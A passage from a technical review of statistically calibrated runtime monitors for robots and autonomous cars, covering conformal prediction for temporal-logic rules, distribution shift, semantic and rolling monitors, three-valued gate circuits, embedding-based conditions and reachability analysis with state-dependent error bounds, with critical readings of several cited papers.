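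Zhao and colleagues remove this penalty by calibrating the largest scaled error over all time steps. At a 5% miss rate, 19 trajectories are then enough for a finite radius, however many steps the rule covers. They also calibrate errors in the predicates, which can give tighter bounds than calibrating errors in the state. For example, if the estimated position of a pedestrian 5 m straight ahead is wrong by 1 m sideways, the distance changes by only 0.1 m. A bound on the position error would have to allow for a 1 m error in every direction, including towards the robot.

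Direct calibration does not show which condition is close to failing. It also requires a new quantile for each new rule, although the network does not need retraining. Indirect calibration gives a separate bound for each condition and time, which a robot can use to plan its next move, for instance by slowing down if only the speed condition is in doubt.

### Combining calibrated intervals

Engineers may already have a calibrated monitor for each of two rules and want to monitor a combination of them. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, propose two ways to do this without training another network. Their monitors predict a low and a high percentile of a system's future robustness. For a true robustness y and a predicted interval from l to u, the calibration score is

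max(l − y, y − u)

Each score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and it is negative if the value lies inside. Both ends of the interval then move outwards by the calibrated quantile of these scores, or inwards if the quantile is negative.

The simpler proposal takes the union of the two calibrated intervals. If the clearance interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the speed interval from 0.1 to 0.5, the union runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Cairoli and colleagues state that the union keeps the coverage of 1 − α for both "and" and "or", but in their proof they wrongly treat "the smaller value is in the union" as equivalent to "at least one of the values is in the union".

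As a counterexample, suppose both intervals run from 0.2 to 0.8, the true clearance margin is −0.1 in 10% of cases, and the true speed margin is −0.1 in a different 10%. All other margins lie inside their intervals. Each interval then has 90% coverage, but the "and" has robustness −0.1 in 20% of cases, so the union covers it only 80% of the time. The general guarantee is therefore 1 − 2α. In the experiments, which aimed for 90% coverage, the union achieved between 89.9% and 94.3%, so this worst case did not arise.

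The union can also be needlessly wide. If clearance lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and speed between −0.3 and 0.1, the union starts at −0.3. A monitor using it could not certify "clearance or speed", even though the clearance interval alone would be enough to do so.

Engineers can instead combine the uncalibrated intervals by the usual interval rules for "and" and "or" and then calibrate the result, using new scores computed from the true robustness of the combined rule. The ranking argument applies directly to these scores, so the coverage is 1 − α however the two conditions depend on each other. Unlike the union bound, this method requires calibration data for the combined rule.

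Cairoli and colleagues tested rules joined by "and" on simulated building heating and gene networks. They compared the intervals with the range that contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. On average, the recalibrated intervals were 10% wider than this range and the unions were 19% wider. Intervals from a network trained for the combined rule were 12.5% wider, so the recalibrated intervals were no less precise than these.

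Both methods handle "and" and "or" but not temporal operators such as "always". Each interval describes a rule's robustness from the current state, but "always" also depends on the rule's robustness from later states, which the system has not yet reached. A past-time monitor could store its earlier intervals, but engineers would have to calibrate on whole windows for the guarantee to cover all the intervals at once. Successive states are also not exchangeable with calibration states drawn independently. When Cairoli and colleagues applied their monitors to runs of 20 successive states, the intervals tended to be slightly too narrow or too wide.

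### Coverage is an average

If a monitor certifies a violated rule, its lower bound must be above the true robustness. A single-moment guarantee therefore limits how often this happens over all random moments:

P(certified and violated) ≤ α

Dividing by the probability of a certificate or of a violation gives the rates that matter to an operator:

share of certificates that are wrong ≤ α / P(certified)

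share of violations that the monitor certifies ≤ α / P(violated)

With α = 0.10, if a monitor certifies 20% of moments, half of its certificates could be wrong. If only 4% of moments violate the rule, as in the Waymo condition described earlier, the limit on the share of violations it certifies is 0.10/0.04. This is above 1, so the 90% guarantee would hold even if the monitor certified every violation.

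Lindemann and colleagues state in their theorem that if the predicted robustness exceeds the radius, the rule holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is their symbol for the miss rate. Their proof covers all cases together, and a footnote says that the probabilities are unconditional, but the theorem's wording is easy to misread as a statement about certified cases alone.

Engineers can reduce α to limit how many violations the monitor certifies. If 4% of moments violate the rule, certifying at most 10% of violations requires α = 0.004, which means at least 249 calibration episodes and a larger radius. Engineers can also calibrate on violations alone, using the estimated robustness in each recorded violation as the score. If the monitor then certifies only estimates above the score at rank k, with α = 0.10, it certifies a new violation at most 10% of the time. It is difficult to record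 enough violations that resemble future ones.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage of rare behaviour. If a bound holds in 94% of common scenes and 14% of rare ones, and rare scenes make up 5% of the total, overall coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for systems with distinct modes, such as a car that may turn left, turn right or go straight on at a junction. Its method, GenQPM, uses a generative network to produce possible future trajectories, sorts them by mode and calibrates an interval for each mode on recordings of that mode.

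This gives the chosen coverage within every mode. It can also narrow the intervals, because a single interval for a safe turn and a dangerous straight path has to include both outcomes. Cairoli and colleagues report substantially narrower intervals than those from methods that ignore modes, in tests that included navigation and a crossroads with several agents.

Calibrating the error bound separately for each mode requires more data. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine cases of a mode, so a mode that occurs in 1% of episodes needs about 900 recorded episodes. With only nine cases, the radius is the largest error among them. Calibration by mode also does not guarantee the same coverage for rare scenes within a mode. Zhao and colleagues suggest scaling the radius by a prediction of the current error, but that guarantee is still an average over all scenes.

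### When deployment differs from calibration

The ranking argument fails if the new episode comes from a different source. Zhao and colleagues restore a guarantee when engineers can limit the size of the change. One measure they use is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, a miss can be at most ε more likely in deployment than in calibration. Calibrating for a miss rate of α − ε therefore ensures a rate of at most α in deployment, and the rank becomes

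⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉

The table shows the effect for 1,000 calibration episodes, α = 0.10 and normally distributed scores with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

| Largest allowed shift ε | Rank of the chosen score | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 901 | 0.13 m |
| 0.05 | 951 | 0.16 m |
| 0.09 | 991 | 0.23 m |
| 0.10 | none | infinite |

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on an F-16 altitude forecast by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet between calibration and deployment. They aimed for 80% coverage and allowed a shift of 0.142, which raises the rank from 1,601 to 1,885 out of 2,000. In 50 repetitions, direct calibration reached the target only with the correction, while indirect calibration reached it even without, because its bounds were already looser than necessary.

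Total variation distance can overstate the effect of a small shift. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a robot arm picks up a box that starts somewhere in a square 20 cm wide, and the square moves by 1 cm along both axes before deployment. The old and new squares overlap by 90.25%, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions is already 0.0975. That uses up nearly all of a 10% miss rate, although a 1 cm move may hardly affect the network's errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the trajectory distributions, and may be much smaller, so they estimate the shift from the scores.

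For the robot arm, that estimate came from 800 trajectories of each kind. An engineer with 800 deployment trajectories and their true states could calibrate on those directly. The correction is more useful when engineers have another reason to trust a limit on the shift, but conformal prediction cannot supply that reason.

Knowing what has changed can help more than knowing how much. If fog affects 2% of calibration episodes and 12% of deployment episodes, and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.10 and the general correction gives an infinite radius for α = 0.10. Separate radii for foggy and clear episodes would still work, because a guarantee that holds within each group holds for any mixture of them. The monitor would need to detect fog, and the distribution of errors within each group would have to stay the same.

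Adaptive methods need no limit on the shift. They change the radius during operation, for example by updating the miss rate used to choose it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a valid bound raises it by 0.001. Nine valid bounds therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% even if conditions change. A lower αₜ means a larger radius, so the bounds widen after a run of misses, but only after the monitor has issued the invalid bounds.

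The update also requires the true value. A forecasting monitor receives it when the predicted time arrives. A monitor of learned perception never observes the true distance, so it would need another source, such as a more accurate sensor or later labelling. Hoxha and colleagues (2026) leave combining adaptive calibration with their vision monitors to future work.

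## How the choice of network output changes the bound

The size of a calibrated radius depends on what engineers train the network to output. For the robot's crossing, a network could estimate the clearance and speed margins in the current frame, the smallest clearance margin over the last five frames, or the robustness of the whole rule. It could also output an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image, which the monitor compares with the embeddings of reference images.

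| Network output | Rules it serves | What engineers calibrate | Effect of a longer horizon on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of each condition now | any rule about these conditions, as far back as the stored estimates go | the margins in single frames | grows for a single-moment guarantee |
| Summary of each time window | "and" and "or" combinations of the chosen windows | the summaries | no direct effect, but long windows may be harder to estimate |
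| Robustness of one rule | that rule | the robustness | no direct effect, but long windows may be harder to estimate |
| Embedding of the image | rules about scenes that resemble the reference pictures | the distance that counts as a match | none, though longer episodes can raise the threshold |

### Frame margins and window summaries

Hoxha and colleagues compare two monitors that can check new rules without retraining. Their rolling monitor estimates the margin of every condition in the current frame and stores the estimates. It checks a rule by applying the usual minima and maxima to the stored estimates.

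For the other monitor, engineers choose a set of time-window conditions in advance, such as "the clearance was sufficient in each of the last five frames". The network estimates each condition's robustness directly. These values form the semantic basis, and the monitor combines them with "and" and "or".

The experiments use seven conditions and five windows, which cover the current frame and the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each condition has an "always" and an "at some time" version for each window, so the semantic basis has 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 values. The rolling network outputs seven values per frame, but the monitor stores them for 17 frames, for a total of 7 × 17 = 119 values.

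The rolling monitor can check more rules than the semantic basis. One example is "in each of the last five frames, the clearance was at least 2 m or the speed was at most 0.5 m/s". This rule holds if clearance fails only in frame 2 and speed fails only in frame 4, but not if both fail in frame 2. The window summaries for clearance and speed can be identical in the two cases, so the semantic basis cannot distinguish them. Engineers would have to add the combined condition to the basis and retrain the network. A missing window length is less of a problem, because the minimum over five frames is never larger than the minimum over four of them, so the monitor can certify an "always" rule over four frames from the five-frame summary.

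The two monitors also calibrate at different stages. The rolling monitor subtracts its radius from the frame margins before taking minima and maxima. Its score is the largest scaled overestimate in any frame and condition that the rule uses, much like the score Zhao and colleagues use for forecasts. The semantic monitor calibrates the summaries after aggregation over time.

At the robot's crossing, the largest clearance overestimate in the five frames is 0.3, so the rolling score for clearance is 0.3. The smallest estimated margin is 0.5 and the smallest true margin is 0.4, so a network that output 0.5 as its summary would have a score of only 0.1. Lengthening the window adds frames in which a large error can occur, so the rolling monitor's score can rise but never fall.

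### What the minimality theorem proves

Hoxha and colleagues prove that the semantic basis is the minimum representation for its family of rules. Suppose a monitor can compute the robustness of every rule in the family, for every possible history, by applying only monotone, 1-Lipschitz functions to some other set of values B. Then B determines the whole semantic basis.

In the proof, each chosen window condition is itself a rule in the family, so B must determine its robustness. Applying this to every window condition gives the semantic basis.

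"Minimum" here refers to information, not to the number of outputs. For one condition and windows that reach back 1, 2 and 4 frames, the semantic basis has six values, but the full history of margins has only five. The monitor could compute the six values from the five, so they contain no extra information, but the network has to output more numbers. Similarly, if engineers added "A and B" to a set that already contains A and B, the semantic basis would gain a value that the monitor could compute as the smaller of two others.

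The proof works for any way of computing the rules from B, but the restriction to monotone, 1-Lipschitz functions matters once the values contain errors. In principle, a single number could encode all 70 values by interleaving their digits, but a tiny error in that number could change some of the decoded values completely. The restriction excludes such encodings and lets the monitor compute a lower bound for every rule from lower bounds on the basis.

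The theorem assumes exact values, so it does not show that a network can learn the semantic basis easily or that the resulting radius is small. Learning may be harder because, in the experiments, the network receives only the four latest images, even for a summary of 17 frames, and has to infer what happened in the other 13 from the current scene. If a pedestrian came too close ten frames ago and has since walked away, the images may contain no sign of this. The rolling monitor would still have its estimate from that frame.

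### Results at the simulated crossing

The crossing data consist of 5,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 500 test episodes. Both monitors use the same type of encoder to compress the images into 128 numbers, but differ in the output that follows it. Hoxha and colleagues also test a baseline that estimates frame margins, calibrates each one separately and divides the allowed miss rate among them using the union bound. For 17 frames and a 10% miss rate, the radius of each interval is the 996th smallest of 1,000 errors, whereas the rolling monitor uses the 901st smallest window score. The baseline's intervals also account for underestimates, unlike the other two monitors.

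The table gives the radius for "there was enough clearance in front throughout the window" under the single-moment guarantee, with the share of moments certified in brackets.

| Frames in the window | Semantic | Rolling | Union-bound baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 (98.9%) | 0.21 (98.6%) | 1.36 (86.7%) |
| 5 | 0.39 (96.7%) | 0.38 (95.8%) | 3.76 (55.9%) |
| 17 | 0.56 (87.4%) | 2.25 (60.0%) | 6.68 (36.2%) |

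For two frames, the rolling monitor has a smaller radius than the semantic monitor. For 17 frames, the rolling monitor's radius is four times the semantic monitor's, and the baseline's is twelve times. Hoxha and colleagues place the crossover at a horizon of about three, although in the table the rolling monitor's radius is still slightly smaller at a horizon of four (five frames).

Occasional large errors would explain the sharp rise in the rolling monitor's radius, which is roughly the level that the largest overestimate exceeds in 10% of windows. That level is 0.38 for five-frame windows and 2.25 for 17-frame windows, because a longer window is more likely to contain a frame with a large error.

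A smaller radius does not always produce more certificates. For two frames, the rolling monitor certifies slightly fewer moments than the semantic monitor, even though its radius is smaller. Taking a minimum over noisy estimates lowers the result even before the monitor subtracts the radius, and this may explain the difference.

This rule held at 100% of test moments (rounded), so the results show how cautious the monitors are but provide almost no evidence about false assurance. The results also use a separate radius for each rule. The reuse theorem allows one radius to cover the whole family of rules, but the published results do not include that radius, which would be at least as large as each separate one.

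### The whole-episode guarantee

Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains its advantage on both data sets when the bounds must hold throughout an episode, but their table supports this only for the Waymo driving data. The table again gives radii for front clearance, with the share of certified moments in brackets.

| Data | Frames in the window | Semantic | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
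| Crossing | 2 | 5.78 (54.2%) | 6.67 (53.0%) |
| Crossing | 5 | 5.82 (49.8%) | 6.67 (49.1%) |
| Crossing | 17 | 5.61 (36.5%) | 6.67 (36.2%) |
| Waymo | 2 | 5.96 (70.7%) | 4.27 (78.8%) |
| Waymo | 5 | 6.36 (64.1%) | 4.27 (75.4%) |
| Waymo | 17 | 8.78 (40.7%) | 4.27 (65.5%) |

At the crossing, the semantic monitor has the smaller radius and certifies slightly more moments for all five rules in the paper. On the Waymo data, the rolling monitor has the smaller radius for all 11 rules but certifies fewer moments for two of them.

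The whole-episode score is the largest error in any frame of the episode, regardless of how the episode is divided into windows. The rolling radius is therefore the same for every window length, and the rolling monitor is penalized for long horizons only under the single-moment guarantee.

### Results on Waymo driving data

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recorded traffic scenes, each 8.8 seconds long at ten frames per second. Hoxha and colleagues used 50,000 scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. They drew the network's input images as overhead views of 64 by 64 pixels. The network never processes camera images, so the test does not include errors from glare, fog or missed detections.

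The next table covers "always" rules under the single-moment guarantee. The paper labels three safety-critical conditions p_s, p_τ and p_h.

| Rule | Frames | Moments when it holds | Semantic radius | Rolling radius | Certified by semantic | Certified by rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front clearance | 2 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Front clearance | 5 | 100% | 0.82 | 1.64 | 96.9% | 91.0% |
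| Front clearance | 17 | 100% | 1.91 | 2.94 | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| Lane change (three clearances) | 5 | 100% | 1.59 | 2.29 | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| p_s | 5 | 96% | 2.11 | 2.25 | 85.0% | 71.9% |
| p_τ | 5 | 62% | 1.92 | 2.03 | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| p_h | 5 | 40% | 3.88 | 4.93 | 21.2% | 14.1% |
| p_s and p_τ and p_h | 5 | 34% | 4.48 | 5.31 | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The semantic monitor has the smaller radius in every row. At 17 frames, its radius is smaller by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of four at the crossing. Its radius more than doubles here between 2 and 17 frames, although Hoxha and colleagues describe it as nearly insensitive to the horizon.

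For p_τ, the semantic monitor certifies twice as many moments as the other monitor. Hoxha and colleagues attribute this to its smaller radius, but the two radii differ by only 5%. A minimum over noisy frames is biased downward, which probably accounts for part of the difference in certified moments.

They also report that neither monitor wrongly certified the lane-change rule. The rule held at 100% of moments (rounded), so the monitors had almost no opportunity to certify it wrongly.

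Both monitors have a smaller radius than the baseline for every rule. The baseline appears to certify more moments than a monitor only for the last rule, which it certifies 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the rolling monitor. The 0.9% is probably an error, because the baseline certifies p_τ, one part of that rule, only 0.1% of the time. A monitor cannot certify a combination more often than one of its parts if it uses the same estimates for both and the combination's radius is at least as large.

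### High precision with many missed violations

The semantic monitor's result for p_s is the Waymo example described earlier, in which 98.5% of the certificates are correct, yet 31.9% of the unsafe moments receive one. The two percentages have different denominators. The published rates correspond to roughly these numbers in every 10,000 moments:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
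| Condition held | 8,372 | 1,228 | 9,600 |
| Condition failed | 128 | 272 | 400 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of certificates that are correct, 8,372 out of 8,500. The false-positive rate is the share of unsafe moments that receive a certificate, 128 out of 400. Because unsafe moments are rare, 128 wrong certificates barely affect precision. A monitor that certified every moment without using the images would have a precision of 96% and a false-positive rate of 100%.

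The comparison reverses for p_τ. The semantic monitor's precision is lower, at 91.4%, but it certifies 7.4% of unsafe moments. In every 10,000 moments, it issues about 280 wrong certificates, more than twice as many as for p_s, but 3,800 of those moments are unsafe, compared with 400 for p_s.

The rolling monitor is safer for p_s, with a precision of 99.4% and a false-positive rate of 10.4%. Replacing it with the semantic monitor adds about 1,310 certificates per 10,000 moments, but about 85 of these (roughly 6.5%) are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the rolling monitor's certificates. The radii are almost equal, so most of the difference must come from the estimates. One possible reason is that a network trained mostly on safe windows outputs values close to the typical value when an image is ambiguous, and so overestimates rare low values.

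### Networks and calibration for one rule

A network trained to output one rule's robustness has only one error to calibrate, so the score needs no maximum over frames or conditions. A longer horizon therefore enlarges the radius only if it makes the robustness harder to estimate. However, the network works for only one rule. Cairoli and colleagues note that their percentile monitors need retraining whenever the rule changes. GenQPM avoids this retraining because it generates trajectories on which a monitor can evaluate any rule.

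With the direct calibration of Lindemann and colleagues, a new rule needs a new radius but no new network. In their driving test, they used the same forecasts for two rules:

- After ten seconds, the car always stays within 2.25 of the lane's centre.
- Whenever the car is at least 1.25 off centre, it begins a five-second stretch within 1.25 of the centre no more than five seconds later.

Two controllers were tested on 100 runs each, with the aim that the lower bound would be valid on 95% of runs. For the rule about staying in the lane, it was valid on 95 runs for each controller. For the rule about returning to the centre, it was valid on 98 runs for one controller and 92 for the other. With only 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, a result of 92 is within normal variation.

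Engineers could apply the same approach to the rolling monitor by evaluating the rule on its stored frame estimates and calibrating the error in the result. At the robot's crossing, the score for the clearance part would be 0.1 instead of 0.3. The network would keep its easier task of estimating current margins, and the radius would no longer have to cover the worst frame in the window. This would need no extra recordings, since the published results already use a separate radius for each rule. Hoxha and colleagues report no results for this combination. Their experiments change the network's output and the calibration stage together, so they do not show how much of the semantic monitor's advantage comes from each.

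### A monitor made of three-valued gates

A network can also output the verdict itself. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network per rule to output 1 for satisfied, −1 for violated or 0 for unknown. The rules cover a future time window, so the network predicts the outcome before the window ends. Its inputs are the rounded values of the conditions at the current step, not images.

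The finished monitor is a logic circuit with memory. Each gate maps two three-valued inputs to a three-valued output, so there are nine input combinations and 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates. During training, a smooth polynomial with nine adjustable coefficients replaces each gate. A search then replaces the polynomials with exact gates, chosen to match the trained network's verdicts as closely as possible.

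The stability guarantee requires gates whose output never falls when an input rises, and 175 gates have this property. If a circuit uses only such gates and its inputs stay constant, its memory has at least one state that stays fixed once reached, but the circuit may never reach it. For example, a circuit that swaps two stored values at every step meets the requirement, yet it alternates forever if it starts with 1 and −1.

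Another property protects the verdict when inputs go missing. It requires gates for which replacing a known input with "unknown" either leaves the output unchanged or makes it unknown. There are 197 such gates, including "and", "or" and "not". In a circuit built entirely from non-constant gates of this kind:

- If all inputs and the memory are unknown, the verdict is unknown.
- Losing an input can change a definite verdict to unknown but cannot reverse it.
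- If the memory starts as entirely unknown and the inputs stay constant, the memory settles after at most as many steps as it has digits.

Damera and colleagues prove the protection against reversed verdicts for a single step with a given memory. The protection extends to a whole run because these gates handle missing information in the memory the same way they handle it in the inputs.

Only 17 non-constant gates have both properties. They include "and" and "or", which are enough for the parts of a rule that need memory. Limiting the search to these 17 gates reduced accuracy too much, so Damera and colleagues also allowed others. In the final circuits, 76% to 86% of the gates had both properties. A single gate without the information property can reverse the final verdict, so the guarantee does not hold for these circuits.

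The test used six rules and 816 simulated 20-step trajectories through a maze. The baseline evaluates each rule exactly on the data available so far. The last column is the share of verdicts that did not reverse when one input went missing.

| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Verdicts not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation of the data so far | 38.2% | not reported |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% |
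| Gates, trained on verdicts from exact values | 69.8% | 91.7% |
| Gates, trained on verdicts from rounded values | 64.0% | 96.7% |

A circuit with the guarantee would score 100% in the last column. Training on rounded values moves the gates closer to that score because the labels are "unknown" whenever the rounded inputs do not determine the rule's result. This training also lowers accuracy. In one example, the circuit trained on exact values never output "unknown", even when all its inputs were missing.

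The paper also states a minimum memory size for each rule, but some circuits need much less. For "always" over 17 steps, the stated minimum is 17 three-valued digits, one per reading. If all readings are definite, the monitor only needs to store how many steps ago the condition last failed, and three digits are enough for that because they can represent 27 values. The formula gives a workable size for a circuit that stores every reading.

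The guarantee covers missing inputs but not wrong ones. If a perception network reports that the clearance is sufficient when it isn't, the circuit cannot correct the error. To benefit from the guarantee, the perception system would have to output 0 for doubtful conditions, which it could do by applying a calibrated radius to each margin.

### Reference images instead of measurements

Kapoor and colleagues remove physical quantities from the rule altogether. In their Embedding Temporal Logic, a condition consists of one or more reference images, a way to measure the distance between embeddings, and a threshold ε. For a current embedding z and reference embeddings g, the condition "the scene resembles the references" has the margin

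ε − min over g of ‖z − g‖

The monitor combines these margins with the usual logical and temporal operators. An engineer can add a condition by supplying new pictures, without training a detector. This works better for "the gripper is holding the object" than for "the clearance is at least 2 m", because distances between embeddings have no fixed relation to metres.

If a disturbance moves z by at most e, the distance from z to the nearest reference changes by at most e, and so does the robustness of any rule made from such conditions. This bound covers disturbances to the image but doesn't show whether the condition matches the real scene. Engineers have no true margin to compare with the estimated one, so they cannot calibrate an error radius as they do for clearance and calibrate ε instead.

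Kapoor and colleagues propose two ways to choose the threshold ε. Both use recordings in which every frame has a true-or-false label. One chooses the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances precision against recall, the share of true cases that the monitor detects. The other, conformal calibration, scores each recording by the largest distance among the frames in which the condition really holds. With 40 recordings and a 10% miss rate, ε is the 37th smallest score. The monitor then detects every frame in which the condition holds in at least 90% of new recordings, on average. The calculation does not use the rule's time window, although longer recordings are more likely to contain a large distance.

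This guarantee protects against false assurance only for some rules. If the rule is "never be near the obstacle", detecting every frame near the obstacle means missing no violation. If the rule is "reach the goal at some time", a threshold that is too high makes the monitor report success too early, and the guarantee does not limit how often this happens, since even an infinite threshold would satisfy it. For a rule with two calibrated conditions, the probability of a missed detection can be twice as large as for a rule with one.

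The table compares the two thresholds for a simulated car and a simulated robot arm. Each pair of numbers gives precision and recall over single frames.

| Condition | Threshold with the best F1 score | Conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Car at the goal | 0.87 and 0.83 | 0.79 and 0.93 |
| Car near the obstacle | 0.69 and 0.94 | 0.70 and 0.92 |
| Arm grasps the object | 0.971 and 0.999 | 0.976 and 0.883 |
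| Arm places the object | 0.901 and 1.000 | 0.926 and 0.916 |

The conformal threshold raises recall only for the car's goal, although Kapoor and colleagues present it as the choice for high recall. In the other three rows, the F1 threshold already detects more than 90% of true cases, so calibrating for a 90% target lowers recall. A smaller target miss rate would correct this, but a 1% rate requires at least 99 recordings. These figures also do not test the guarantee directly, because it concerns the share of recordings with no missed frame.

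For the car's goal, the monitor agrees with the true label in 98.6% of frames. This is weak evidence that the monitor detects the goal reliably, because the precision and recall imply that the car is at the goal in only about 5% of frames. A monitor that never reported the goal would agree in about 95% of frames.

Across three simulated manipulation tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.817. Two methods that detect unusual embeddings scored 0.790 and 0.751. With the conformal threshold, the method's average fell to 0.789, so it no longer outperformed the better alternative.

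On five recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset, the method's average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. The method also identified the correct order of the task's phases in four of the recordings, but failed on the other, in which different phases had similar embeddings.

Another DROID test used 15 recordings in which a robot holds an object and then releases it. The monitor detected every frame after the release, but only 16.2% of its "released" reports were correct, and it agreed with the true label in 16.3% of frames. It must therefore have reported "released" in practically every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before it grasps an object as after it lets go. They also report that the monitor found the correct order, holding followed by release, in every recording.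 But because it reported a release in nearly every frame, any hold it detected before the last frames would be followed by a release. All 15 recordings contained the correct order, so the test could not show whether the monitor would notice a wrong one.

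## Verifying the whole autonomous system

A bound on the error in a distance estimate does not show whether a robot will stop in time. The controller acts on the estimate, its command moves the robot, and the robot's new position affects the next image and the next error. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call for a formal method that extends statistical guarantees for learned components to the whole system. One way is to combine a calibrated error bound with reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach from its possible starting states.

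### From an error bound to a set of states

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the closed loop with three equations:

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ,  uₖ = h(yₖ),  xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Here g(x) is the true value of the quantity that the network estimates, v is the network's error and y is the estimate. The controller h turns the estimate into a command u, and the motion model f gives the next state. The error term replaces the camera and the network, so the analysis needs no model of the images. It proceeds as follows:

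1. Start with the set of all possible initial states.
2. Add every error within the bound to the true values, which gives the set of possible estimates.
3. Apply the controller to get the set of possible commands.
4. Apply the motion model to get the set of possible next states.
5. Repeat for every time step and check that no set contains an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a robot approaches a standing pedestrian and aims to stop 3 m away. At each step it moves forward by half of the estimated distance beyond 3 m, or backward if the estimate is below 3 m. If the true clearance is d and the error is v, the next clearance is

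d − 0.5·(d + v − 3) = 0.5·d + 1.5 − 0.5·v

The robot starts 5 m away, and its error is at most 0.3 m in either direction. The table compares the exact range of clearances with the range from ordinary interval arithmetic.

| Step | Exact range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 to 4.15 m | 3.85 to 4.15 m |
| 2 | 3.28 to 3.73 m | 3.13 to 3.88 m |
| 3 | 2.99 to 3.51 m | 2.54 to 3.96 m |
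| 4 | 2.84 to 3.41 m | 1.91 to 4.34 m |

The exact range of the clearance never falls below 2.7 m, because the controller corrects earlier deviations. Interval arithmetic treats the clearance and the command as unrelated, so it does not account for this correction. The range it computes grows by more than half at every step, and by step 4 the analysis can no longer rule out a clearance below 2 m. With an error bound of 0.6 m, this happens at step 3.

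Geng and colleagues limit this growth with Taylor models, each of which consists of a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error. Like affine forms, the polynomial preserves the dependencies between values. Even so, the effects of a pessimistic error bound can grow over time. The bound enlarges the set of possible states, which may then include states where the network is less accurate, and the larger errors there enlarge the next set. It can also leave the controller's decision open. If a car steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of an estimate, and the range of estimates includes zero, the analysis has to follow both choices, so ten such steps can produce 1,024 branches.

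### Error bounds that depend on the state

A network's error often depends on where the system is and how it is moving. Images may blur at high speed, and laser beams may reflect badly at certain angles. A single error bound for the whole run has to cover the worst of these situations, so Geng and colleagues calibrate a separate bound for each region of the state space:

1. They record complete runs with the controller in use and divide the possible states into box-shaped regions.
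2. They divide the allowed miss rate α among the regions, so that region i gets αᵢ and the shares add up to α.
3. For each run that enters a region, they take the largest error that occurs there. Split conformal prediction turns these values into an error bound for the region.
4. The reachability analysis applies the bound of the region that contains the true state. If the set of possible states overlaps several regions, it follows each part separately.

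By the union bound, all the regional bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, the true state stays within the computed sets, because it could leave them only after an error exceeded its bound. The proof allows any dependence between successive errors, but the new run must come from the same source as the recorded ones.

The allowed miss rate is divided among regions instead of time steps, which requires less data. With seven equal regions and α = 0.05, each region is allowed a miss rate of 0.71%. If all 1,500 calibration runs enter a region, its bound is the 1,491st smallest error. Dividing the same 5% among 90 time steps would require at least 1,799 runs for a finite bound.

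Suppose the robot's perception error can reach 1.2 m when the pedestrian is more than 3.5 m away but only 0.3 m at shorter distances. With a bound of 1.2 m everywhere, the clearance can fall to 1.9 m at the fifth step, even in the exact analysis. With the two regional bounds, the clearance never falls below 2.65 m.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries and the shares of α. It tries many random divisions, keeps the best half and recombines those. Its objective gives more weight to regions the system visits often and to early time steps, because an early overestimate of the set affects every later step. Geng and colleagues use separate recordings for this search and for calibration, so fitting the regions to the data does not invalidate the bounds.

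### Mountain Car and a small racing car

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from images. In the second system, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using laser scans. A network and a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions, estimate how far the car is from its intended path.

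The baseline calibrates a bound that varies with time instead of state. For each system, the table compares the baseline version that had the smallest total set size with two versions of the regional method. The target coverage was 95%, and each test used 2,000 new runs.

| System and method | Total set size | Verification time | Runs within the error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 256.0 h | 95.2% |
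| Mountain Car, 3 regions | 6.072 | 100.1 h | 95.3% |
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 48.4 h | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 212.5 h | 97.5% |
| Racing car, 4 regions | 2.596 m² | 225.7 h | 97.1% |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 195.5 h | 94.6% |

Using seven regions for Mountain Car reduced the total set size by 21% but made verification take more than five times as long. For the racing car, the reduction was only 0.5%. The nine-region analysis proved that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm for the best baseline version. With too few regions, the method did worse than the baseline on both systems.

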